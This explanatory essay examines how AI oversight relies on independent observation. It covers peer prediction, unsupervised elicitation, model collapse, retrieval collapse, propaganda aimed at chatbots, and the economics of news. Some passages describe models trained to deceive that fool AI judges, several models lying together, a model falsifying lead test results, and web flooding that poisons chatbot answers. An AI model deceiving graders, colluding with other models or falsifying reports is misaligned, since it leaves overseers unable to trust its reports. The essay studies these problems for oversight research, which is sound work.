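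The official might talk privately to someone who could keep her name secret. Reporters have gone to jail to keep promises of secrecy, as Judith Miller of the New York Times did for 85 days in 2005. A company's chatbot can make the same promise, but the company may be unable to keep it. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. A newsroom could run an AI interviewer on a computer that stores nothing, and some sources might prefer this to meeting a stranger. They would still rely on the newsroom to resist a court order or protect them from an angry employer.

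### Respondents who don't exist

Household surveys depend on people in an even more basic way, because only the respondents know the answers. Some researchers have nevertheless tried to replace respondents with language models. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real participants in a US election survey and asked it how warmly each participant felt towards various groups. The simulated answers were close to the real ones on average but varied too little.

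The researchers then estimated how characteristics such as age or party related to these feelings. For 48 percent of the relationships, the simulated data gave a significantly different result from the real data. In 32 percent of those cases, or about 15 percent of all relationships, the relationship pointed in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different results three months later. An analyst with only the simulated data couldn't have known which results to discard.

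*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) got better results by interviewing the people first. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to a long-running social survey. The model was right 69 percent of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81 percent of their answers, so the model was 85 percent as accurate as they were. Simulations based only on demographic details scored about 71 percent on the same relative measure.

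These results count against premise 3 for interviewers, since a machine conducted the interviews, but support it for respondents, because much of the accuracy came from what real people had said. A simulation built in spring also can't show how residents feel about a lead scandal that breaks in summer. It could help a statistical office test its questions cheaply, but using it in place of the survey would mean reporting a prediction as a measurement. Real online surveys have a related problem because some of their answers may now come from AI.

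### Recordings and testimony

Philosophers have debated how far people can rely on machines, and on one another, to learn about events they didn't see. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings help keep testimony honest. If the mayor of the invented town denies having promised to replace the pipes, a recording can prove him wrong. If he knows somebody might be recording, he will also choose his words more carefully, even if nobody is. Rini fears that deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, will weaken both effects, because the mayor can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

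Don Fallis explains the damage in terms of probability in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021). A video carries information about an event if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the mayor took a bribe, and that a video of it would surface half the time if he did. If he didn't, there is a 1 percent chance that someone would produce a convincing fake. A viewer who sees the video should be about 85 percent confident that he took the bribe. If fakes become easier to make and that 1 percent rises to 10, even a genuine video justifies only 36 percent confidence.

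Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that people have faked photographs for about as long as photography has existed. In his view, recordings were trustworthy largely because of social practices, such as norms for making and sharing them, and similar practices can deal with deepfakes. US courts already have such a practice. Federal rules allow some machine-generated records as evidence without a live witness if a qualified person, who needn't have seen the event, certifies that the process that produced them gives accurate results.

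Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) bears on whether an AI system's report can give anyone knowledge. Lackey argues against a common view that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. She imagines a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. The teacher's pupils can learn facts that she doesn't believe and therefore doesn't know. A defender of the common view can reply that the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists whose work she teaches.

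Another of Lackey's examples is harder to answer in this way. Brain damage makes a woman called Bertha mistake deer for horses, but it also makes her lie about what she thinks she saw, so she reports a deer whenever she sees one. Lackey argues that Bertha's listeners can learn from her that there was a deer, although nobody knew it before them. If so, a reliable report can give listeners knowledge that the speaker lacks.

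Lackey's argument supports the case for machine observers because it makes the reliability of a report more important than whether the reporter understands or believes it. But Bertha had at least been near a deer, whereas a language model with only old documents has had no contact with this week's water. If one of Bertha's two faults healed, her reports would become unreliable, and her listeners would find out only by comparing them with actual deer.

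### Independence without people

Human observers aren't always independent. In Flint, state officials told the city to drop two samples, and city staff chose which homes to sample. As kevinbdsouza points out, a second machine helps more if it repeats the work from the raw data instead of only reviewing the first machine's account. The same is true of a second person.

Accountability for results is harder to hand over to a machine. Smith and colleagues report testing 29,527 recipes on 480 plates, while OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000 on 580. The paper's own counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008. The differences may have an ordinary explanation, such as different rules for excluding plates, and they don't change the cost per gram. A reader who wants to know can write to two scientists named in the paper, whose reputations depend partly on the answer. A laboratory that falsifies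 lead results can lose its licence. A company can withdraw a model that falsifies them, but it isn't clear that the threat of withdrawal would make the model more careful.

Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Overseers need observations that the system being judged didn't control and that some person or organisation is accountable for. The observer often needn't be human, except when the fact in question is what somebody feels, thinks or will reveal only in confidence. In the invented town, sensors could do most of the technician's work, but somebody outside the AI company would still have to choose the addresses, make sure the sensors were on the right side of any filter, and occasionally take a sample to a laboratory. If the company ran the sensors itself, hiring people to read them wouldn't make the readings much more trustworthy.

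## Training and grading models without new observation

A trustworthy sensor can improve an AI system only if its readings reach the system or the people who grade it. Suppose the invented town replaces its lead pipes in May, and new readings show cleaner water. Developers can include the readings in the text they use to train the next model. Raters can consult them when they label a model's answers, and test writers can put them in an answer key. The readings can also show whether a forecast that a model made in April was right. A model can also find them on a web page just before it answers, which is called retrieval.

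Training text stops at a cut-off date, so a model whose text ends in April will describe the old pipes after they have been replaced, often for months, unless it looks them up. A label is correct only while the fact behind it remains true. A rater who marked "the water exceeds the limit" as true in March was right, but a developer who reuses that label in June will reward a false answer. Answer keys also go out of date, and they can stay in use for years because researchers want to compare new models with old ones. Retrieval can be much faster, since a model can use a page published the same day, but somebody must first publish the information.

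How soon a lack of new observation matters depends on how quickly the fact in question can change. The boiling point of water at sea level doesn't change, lead levels can change over months, and a county can move a polling place the day before an election.

### Forecasts that events settle

A forecasting model estimates the probability that an event will happen, and the developer waits for the outcome, which serves as the label and determines the reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents this as a way to train models without annotators. A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the model's forecast is *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² +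 (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting the probability it actually estimates.

Turtel and colleagues used this penalty to train a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, according to *FutureWorld* (2026). *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 percent. It also warns that overtrained models may give forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent, which is probably a sign that they aren't researching the question properly.

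Turtel and colleagues' model worked from information that somebody had collected for it. Newer systems also train models to search for evidence. *FutureWorld* does this with a live stream of questions, and *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the outcome of each event to reward the decisions an agent made on several earlier dates.

Outcomes bring in new facts, but somebody still has to observe them. A statistical office's survey settles a question about May's unemployment rate, and water samples settle whether the town will pass its next lead test. If the official figure is wrong, the model gets the wrong reward. Forecasting also leaves out claims that nobody will check, such as whether a technician ran the taps last summer.

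### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction is a way to pay raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports, so nobody has to check the reports. It relies on the assumption that people who look at the same thing and report it honestly will tend to agree.

Suppose an AI company asks raters to mark 1,000 answers about the town as true or false, and half the answers are true. For each answer, a rater can make a phone call that takes a dollar's worth of time and gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time. The company pays each rater $10 whenever their verdict matches another rater's. If two raters both make the calls and their mistakes are independent, they agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so each earns an average of $7.20 per answer after the cost of the call. If everyone marks every answer "true" without calling anybody, they always agree and earn $10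 per answer, but the company doesn't learn which answers are true.

A better scheme rewards raters only for agreeing more often than they would by chance. It estimates the rate of chance agreement from their verdicts on different answers and subtracts it from the rate at which they actually agree. Raters who always say "true" would agree by chance every time, so they get no reward. Careful raters who agree 82% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50%, are rewarded for the difference of 32 percentage points.

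| What all the raters do | Pay for any agreement | Pay for agreement above chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the calls and report honestly | $7.20 | $2.20 |
| Mark everything "true" | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| Mark long answers "true" and short ones "false" | $10.00 | $5.00 |

The last row shows a problem with the better scheme. Suppose half of the answers are long, and length has nothing to do with truth. Raters who judge by length always agree, and their verdicts vary enough for the agreement to look informative. They earn more than twice as much as the careful raters, although they make no calls.

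Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness affects all schemes that use only the raters' reports and don't require the designer to know in advance how the raters' information is distributed. For each of them, there are situations in which every rater does better by coordinating on a low-effort, useless clue than by doing the work, and the designer can't tell from the reports which clue the raters used.

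Spot checks can solve this problem. Suppose a trusted supervisor, who is always right, checks some of the answers. The company pays raters for agreeing with her more often than chance on those answers, and pays a flat fee for the rest. On each checked answer, an honest rater earns $4 on average and a rater who goes by length earns nothing. Judging an answer honestly costs the rater $1, so honest work is more profitable once the supervisor checks more than 25 percent of the answers. If the company replaces the flat fee with peer prediction, she has to check at least 48 percent before the group earns more from honest work than from going by length. Raising the payment from $10 to $100 lowers the first threshold to 2.5 percent, but the second only to 33 percent.

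Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for all the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they knew of. Under fairly mild conditions, spot checks alone never need more checking than spot checks combined with peer prediction. When each rater's pay depends on the others' reports, the supervisor has to break up a profitable arrangement among all of them, whereas with a flat fee she only has to make honesty worthwhile for each rater separately. The proof assumes that rewards are free to the person who sets them, which is reasonable for course grades but less so for wages. In some experiments with people, participants reported honestly, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

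Peer prediction has trouble even with raters who don't coordinate. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) study raters who observe more than the form lets them report. An inspector might see anything from slight discoloration to brown water but have only two boxes to tick. They find that in this setting, under several well-known schemes, most of the reporting patterns that earlier theory predicted would be stable are not. They propose a more robust scheme that gives the designer more choice over where raters set the threshold between reports.

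### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to AI systems. It scores one model's answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, predict a second model's answer. If reading the first answer raises the probability the expert gives to the second model's actual answer from 10 to 40 percent, the score is the natural log of 4, about 1.39. If the expert was already certain of the second model's answer, the score is zero.

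Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters did worse when it graded the answers directly. In other tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the experts.

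The method's theory assumes that the models share the same background beliefs, or that there are many models with varied beliefs drawn from the same population. It rules out gains from one model lying alone, but Qiu and colleagues leave open the problem of several models lying together. Their 37,079 questions came from standard tests in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, where honest models share a lot of relevant knowledge. For the town's water, the models may share only one newspaper article. An answer copied from it would help the expert predict the other models' answers very well, whether or not the technician had run the taps.

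*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses peer prediction to test whether human raters add information beyond what a chatbot could provide. It measures how well the raters' answers agree after accounting for the answers that language models give. This works only if the company collecting the ratings has samples of the low-effort answers it wants to discount. Such samples are easy to get when raters paste from a known chatbot. They would be harder to get when raters judge responses by their length, because the company would first have to think of that shortcut.

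### Training on a model's own consistency

Instead of comparing raters, a developer can look for labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims and searched for the most coherent way to mark them true or false. Their score for a set of labels *D* is

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

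Here *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between *P* and *I*. Marking two different answers to the same sum as true is a contradiction, for example. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score and occasionally one that doesn't, which helps it escape from poor solutions. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced.

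A model trained this way scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 percent for one trained on the correct labels. It scored 68.0 percent at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5 percent for a model trained on crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Scored by another of Anthropic's models, it did about as well overall as a version trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. They write that they were initially very sceptical of their results, so one of them replicated these on a different model with separate code.

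The method works because the model was trained on an enormous amount of text, including many corrections of common misconceptions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that the process is unsupervised only if one ignores this earlier training. The researchers also designed a test that the method was bound to fail. They defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun and withheld this definition from the model. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the training text could reveal the definition.

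Yesterday's events are private in much the same way. Suppose a water main in the town burst last night. Marking "the main burst" as either true or false is consistent with everything the model has read. The model may be more likely to choose "false", because most mains don't burst on most nights. Searching further for a coherent set of labels could make the model more confident, but it can't provide evidence about the main.

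Even when a model has the relevant knowledge, methods that rely on consistency may elicit something else. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on political statements from PolitiFact. When they asked for the statements to be sorted into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, because that difference was more prominent to the model. No method worked reliably on training sets in which nearly all examples had the same label, or on sets that mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Combining methods helped only partly. The tests used open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and an algorithm similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute, so stronger models or algorithms might do better.

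### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler way to train without labels is to have a model answer the same question many times and reward the most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared this with several methods that reward a model for confidence. All of them strengthened what the model already preferred. Accuracy first rose and then fell, and when it fell depended mainly on what the model knew before training. If a model gives the same answer 60 percent of the time, this training can teach it to give that answer every time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

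Developers can reward a model for trying other answers as well. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that this doesn't correct a wrong majority if the reward treats all answers alike. The model still produces the right answer in some samples, but its order of preference doesn't change. Relying on a model's stated confidence is also unsafe. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* tested four families of models and found that their stated confidence was highest when they were making things up.

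Wrong votes may do less harm than this suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why training on majority votes can closely follow training on verified answers, and whether the errors across a batch of problems push the model in a common direction. If they mostly cancel out, the model can still improve. He and colleagues also found that training on a small set of problems could help even when every initial majority was wrong. But errors about new facts seem less likely to cancel out. If a model's knowledge of the town ends before May, its mistakes about the pipes, the lead readings and the safety of the water will all favour the old situation.

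### Models that learn from model-written text

Labels are a small part of what a model learns from, and much of the rest now comes from other models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that a model can deteriorate when developers train it on text from earlier versions of itself. In this process, known as model collapse, its output becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling what people originally wrote.

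*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) uses a die to show how repeated copying loses information. If you roll a fair die ten times and make a new die whose numbers come up as often as they did in those rolls, there is a 73 percent chance that the new die will lack at least one number. Any die copied from it will lack that number too. With text, rare facts and unusual phrasings are likely to disappear first.

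In these experiments, each generation of synthetic text replaced the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when researchers kept the original data and added the synthetic text to it. Developers can store old text cheaply, so this finding removes much of the original worry. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on this growing mixture can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses the need to keep the share of real data high enough.

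These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different standards. A model can avoid getting worse with each generation and still fall short of what it would have achieved with real data alone. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 while AI-written text has spread across the web, so the severe form of collapse hasn't happened so far.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model the decline by assuming that the value of AI's work falls linearly as more people use it. They prove that if people would have done a task without AI, and the decline is steep enough that some of them still do it themselves, AI leaves people worse off on average. They list journalism among the tasks where this could happen. The result applies only if the decline is that steep, and the experiments with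 retained data give some reason to doubt that it is.

Keeping the original data preserves old facts but doesn't add new ones. A developer who keeps the town's lead table from before May will have an accurate record of the pipes at that time, but the table won't show that those pipes are now gone.

### Retrieving pages that a model wrote

Retrieval should help with new facts, but a model may also have written the newest pages. Druck and Smith simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave a model a question and several web pages, collected ten answers, and had the model expand one or more of them into an online article. The articles then replaced some of the original pages or joined them in a searchable collection, and the process repeated.

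The researchers counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers said essentially the same thing or, for questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", named exactly the same people or products. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 percent ended in collapse. Collapse often started early. In one set of questions, 23 percent had collapsed after the model's own article replaced a single page, compared with 29 percent when such articles replaced every page. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the pages would predict, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. A control without the models' articles didn't collapse.

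The simulations left out some things that would slow collapse on the real web, especially new pages from other writers. But AI-written pages are already common in search results. Druck and Smith ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. It classified 38.9 percent of them as at least partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7 percent in June. Detectors make mistakes, so these figures are rough.

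They also left out factual questions with one right answer, reasoning that the answers should be identical from the start. Their results therefore show a loss of variety but don't measure any loss of accuracy. For oversight, it matters more whether a model's preference for its own articles can also keep a false answer in circulation. To test this, researchers could plant one wrong lead reading in a model-written article and count how many rounds the error lasts when checked against the laboratory's table.

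### Questions that few reliable pages answer

The laboratory's table might not be online. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd called a search with few or no reliable results a "data void". Anyone who publishes a page on the subject can reach the top of the results, and that page may contain propaganda or an honest mistake. If the only page about the town's new pipes is a resident's blog post that gives the wrong street, a chatbot that searches for them will probably repeat the error.

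Researchers disagree about how much this explains why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. The network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers, and NewsGuard concluded that it was aiming at AI systems. On this view, propagandists publish so much that models absorb it in training or find it when they search, a strategy others have called "LLM grooming".

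Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found much less repetition of disinformation. About 5 percent of answers repeated it, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often to say a claim was disputed. These references were concentrated in answers to questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame gaps in coverage more than successful manipulation.

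The two rates aren't directly comparable, because NewsGuard asked only about stories the network had spread and worded some questions as a person trying to spread them might. The two explanations could both be true, since a propagandist may publish on thousands of subjects expecting some to have no competing coverage. But they suggest different remedies. AI companies can block the network's sites if volume is the main problem. If the main problem is gaps in coverage, blocking one network still leaves the question without a good answer, so somebody has to report on the subject or the chatbot has to respond that it has no good answer.

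### Answer keys that experts revise

However facts reach a model, somebody has to grade the result, and expert graders are less reliable than developers might hope. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known labels among them, and the specialists got only 60.8 percent of these right. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so at least 33 of the specialists' roughly 56 mistakes were failures to spot a planted error.

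The researchers then used a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI checker goes through the same claims and must submit evidence whenever it disagrees with the answer key. A specialist compares this evidence with the reasons recorded for the existing label and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The checker then receives a score based on the revised key. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9 percent.

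The specialists did not always accept the AI checker's answers. On 22.4 percent of the hidden claims, a specialist who had been wrong accepted the checker's correct answer. On another 13.3 percent, the specialist rejected a wrong answer from the checker, and on 2.8 percent, the specialist gave up a correct answer for the checker's wrong one. The original labels took about two thirds of the specialists' time, and the three rounds of revision together took the rest.

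Specialists who struggle to judge a claim from scratch may thus be quite good at settling a specific disagreement about it. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, but the procedure helps only when the specialist and the checker disagree. On 11.2 percent of the hidden claims, both were wrong, and the specialist's answer stayed wrong. If an answer key and an AI checker rely on the same false table of lead readings, the procedure will never send the claim to an auditor.

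Huang and colleagues also used AI systems as auditors. A weaker system auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They interpret this as a sign that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. They acknowledge that their checkers only compare claims with existing literature and can't run new experiments where it is missing or contradictory. Future revisions of the answer key will rely mainly on AI auditors, which could gradually adapt it to the habits of the systems it is used to grade. To guard against this, they plan to bring the experts back once revisions have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts.

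### Where and when to vote

Some answer keys need revision much more often. Election offices publish deadlines and polling places themselves, so a chatbot can usually answer a voter's question without new reporting, as long as it finds the current page.

Anyone who grades a chatbot's answers needs an up-to-date answer key. If a county moved a polling place in October, a grader using a key from September would mark the new address wrong and reward the chatbot for sending voters to the old one.

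## Why gathering facts is underpaid, and how AI changes the incentive

A county tells voters where to vote because that is part of its job, and taxpayers cover the cost. In the invented town, nobody has a duty to find out why two rows are missing from the lead table. The local paper might investigate, but only if it can recover the cost.

Economists call a fact like this a public good. One resident can learn it without leaving less of it for the others, and once the paper prints it, people who never paid can hear it from a neighbour, the radio or a chatbot.

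Suppose the investigation would cost the newspaper $10,000, and the answer is worth $1 to each of 50,000 residents. If the newspaper can capture 30 percent of that value through subscriptions and advertising, it earns $15,000 and investigates. If it can capture only 10 percent, it would earn $5,000, so it doesn't investigate. The residents then go without an answer worth $50,000 to them, $40,000 more than it would have cost to find.

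The paper breaks even at 20 percent. A fall from 30 to 21 percent costs it most of its profit, but readers see no difference because the story still appears. If the figure falls below 20 percent, the paper drops the investigation. Stories that were already close to breaking even go first, and these are often expensive and of interest to few people.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, trace the problem to the cost of copying. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more copy, which for information is almost nothing. Selling a fact privately is also awkward, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. A buyer can't judge what the fact is worth without hearing it, and then no longer needs to pay for it.

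Societies have worked around this with copyright, secrecy, public money and monopolies. Copyright provides only limited help, because it covers the wording of an article and not the facts in it. The effort of extracting useful facts from long documents also gave publishers some protection, but Vincent and colleagues expect AI to remove much of it.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that people can also spend too much on gathering information when the main reward is knowing something slightly before everyone else. Ten reporters racing to publish the same announcement add little, though ten who count the same crowd separately may catch one another's mistakes.

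### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 argument was about financial markets. In plain steps, it runs like this:

1. A mining company may have found copper. A trader can find out by paying a geologist $1,000.
2. Traders who learn that there is copper buy shares, and the price rises.
3. Other traders see the price rise. If it reflects everything the geologist found, they now know as much as the traders who paid.
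4. The traders who paid do no better on their trades than anyone else, and they are $1,000 poorer. Next time, nobody hires a geologist.
5. But then the price contains no information about copper, and a single trader who hired a geologist could make a fortune.

So prices can't reveal everything if finding things out costs money. Something else, such as people selling shares because they need cash, has to obscure the information in prices enough for informed traders to earn back what they spent.

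A chatbot that repeats every finding as soon as a newspaper publishes it is like a price that reveals everything. At present, its mistakes keep it from being fully revealing. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe these errors as a natural brake, because readers who can't fully trust a chatbot still visit the original source. Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, agrees that this brake will weaken as AI becomes more accurate.

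The comparison is weakest at step 5. In a share market, gathering information is more rewarding when other traders are uninformed, because the only informed trader can profit before the rest learn the same facts. The only newspaper left in a town also gains something, because it has less competition for readers. But the chatbot can still repeat the newspaper's story the same day, so there is less reason to expect the problem to correct itself.

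### Fewer visits, less news

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model a stock of truthful information that steadily goes out of date while publishers add to it. Publishers earn money only from the time people spend with them directly. If AI and other intermediaries take a share *λ* of people's reading time, the flow of new information rises and falls with

(1 − *λ*) · *v* / *c*,

where *v* is the value readers place on new information and *c* is the cost of producing it. A higher *λ* always means less new information.

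AI also makes information easier to process and pass on. This lowers the cost of research but makes news less valuable to the people who get it first. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare the stock of information to a pie. AI immediately gives everyone a larger slice, and people praise it. If publishers then produce less, the pie shrinks, and everyone may end up with less than before.

The decline could be abrupt, although the numbers behind the paper's diagrams are only illustrative. When the intermediaries' share of reading time rises from 20 to 40 percent, the long-run stock of information shrinks by about a fifth. When their share goes slightly above 50 percent, the stock gradually falls to zero, because publishers in the model need existing information to produce more.

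Publishers can also print falsehoods, which cost less to produce. With the same illustrative settings, and 60 percent of readers able to recognise a lie, publishers print only the truth as long as a lie costs at least 40 percent as much to produce as a true report. If AI lowers that figure to 25 percent, three quarters of what they publish is false. The model leaves out real publishers' need to protect their reputations. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted sources.

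In their newspaper article, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet argue that AI is already good enough to take away publishers' income but not good enough to do their investigations. Li's main complaint is that, without realistic numbers, a reader can't tell how large the effects would be or which matter most.

### Knowledge as a by-product

People also gather facts without expecting payment. Suppose a resident wants to know whether the pipe into her house is lead. She scratches it, looks up photographs, asks her neighbours and posts the answer on the street's message board. She only cares about her own pipe, but posts like hers help everyone work out which houses are likely to have lead pipes. If an AI system can identify her pipe from one photograph, she has no reason to ask around or post anything.

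Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI advice can weaken people's incentive to learn. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. The same effort produces both, but people make it to learn about their own situation, because one person's contribution to the shared knowledge is too small to benefit that person. AI advice about their situation therefore reduces their effort. General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it, and as it shrinks, knowing one's own situation becomes less useful, which discourages effort further.

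Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists measure as an elasticity. If the elasticity is 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward for additional effort reduces effort by about a third.

Four is also the critical elasticity in the model. When general knowledge is close to zero, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people actually make falls only by half, which is more than enough to maintain knowledge, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge declines to zero.

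Below 4, better AI advice lowers the long-run level of general knowledge but doesn't create a trap. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses it. One that starts with plenty keeps it unless the advice exceeds a certain level of accuracy.

The model implies that AI advice can be too accurate for society's good. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. It also notes that knowledge wouldn't disappear where people have to keep learning anyway, as in professions with compulsory training.

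### Objections to the collapse model

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) take the mechanism seriously but point out that nobody has measured the elasticity it depends on. Their own elasticity measures how effort responds to AI accuracy, while Acemoglu and colleagues' measures how effort responds to reward. An estimate of one therefore wouldn't directly show whether the other is above 4.

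They also ask what people do with the effort they save. If the resident spends her free evening finding out why the council hasn't replaced the pipes, AI may have increased what the town knows. Kallel and El Louadi write that the mechanism would fail outright if people systematically did this. Activity on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, which fits the model. But some of those discussions may have moved to private chats, which an AI company may still have on record but other programmers can't read.

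They also object that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. This is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues drop the assumption in an extension. If machines supply some new general knowledge regardless of what people do, the total never falls to zero, although better advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind programs that learn from games or formal proofs, but a public network of lead sensors would enter the equations in the same way.

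In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations never overlap and are made up of identical people, and argues that including older people would change its results about stability. For example, a retired plumber who likes explaining pipes to the neighbours may keep doing so however good the chatbot is.

The assumption that advice about one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge seems the most doubtful for many everyday decisions. A resident can benefit from being told to replace her pipe even if she knows nothing about plumbing. The assumption may be right for a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease.

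### The cost of checking

Somebody must also pay to find out whether a reported fact is true. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to become the main limit on how much useful work AI can do. They write the cost of verifying a task as

*w* · *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until events show whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. For a programming error, *t* may be a few milliseconds, while for an investment it may be years. More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but doesn't give people more experience. Experience may even decline, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people acquire it.

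Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing range of tasks that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. Companies will have reason to use AI for them anyway, since they keep the gains and other people bear much of the risk. Using AI to check the work wouldn't solve the problem if the checkers missed the same errors.

This conclusion follows partly from a definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program can run it, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary work that machines can do rather than as verification. The verification that remains is scarce because it is defined as whatever machines can't yet check. Sensors under the town's sinks would make it cheaper to find out about the water, whether they counted as verification or as ordinary work.

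Catalini and colleagues also predict that profits will move towards whoever owns reliable ground truth, whereas Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect the producers of facts to earn less. Both can be right, because earnings depend on whether the owner can keep the fact from people who haven't paid. A laboratory can charge an AI company for unpublished test results, but a newspaper can't withhold its facts once they are in print. Catalini and colleagues themselves want governments to treat ground truth as a public good.

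When checking costs too much, careful producers can lose their income even if nobody copies them. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) makes this argument mainly about work that takes years of learning, but it also applies to fieldwork. Suppose a magazine buys reports from people who visited the taps, worth $150 each, and from people who generated them with AI, worth $50 each. A perfect check would be worth $100 per report. A check half as good is worth $50, so the magazine would pay $30 for it. If better imitations make the check only a fifth as good as a perfect one, it is worth $20, and the magazine stops checking.

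The magazine then pays everyone the average value, which is $100 if half the reports are genuine. A reporter whose visits cost $110 gives up. That lowers the average, so the reporter with the next most expensive visits gives up too.

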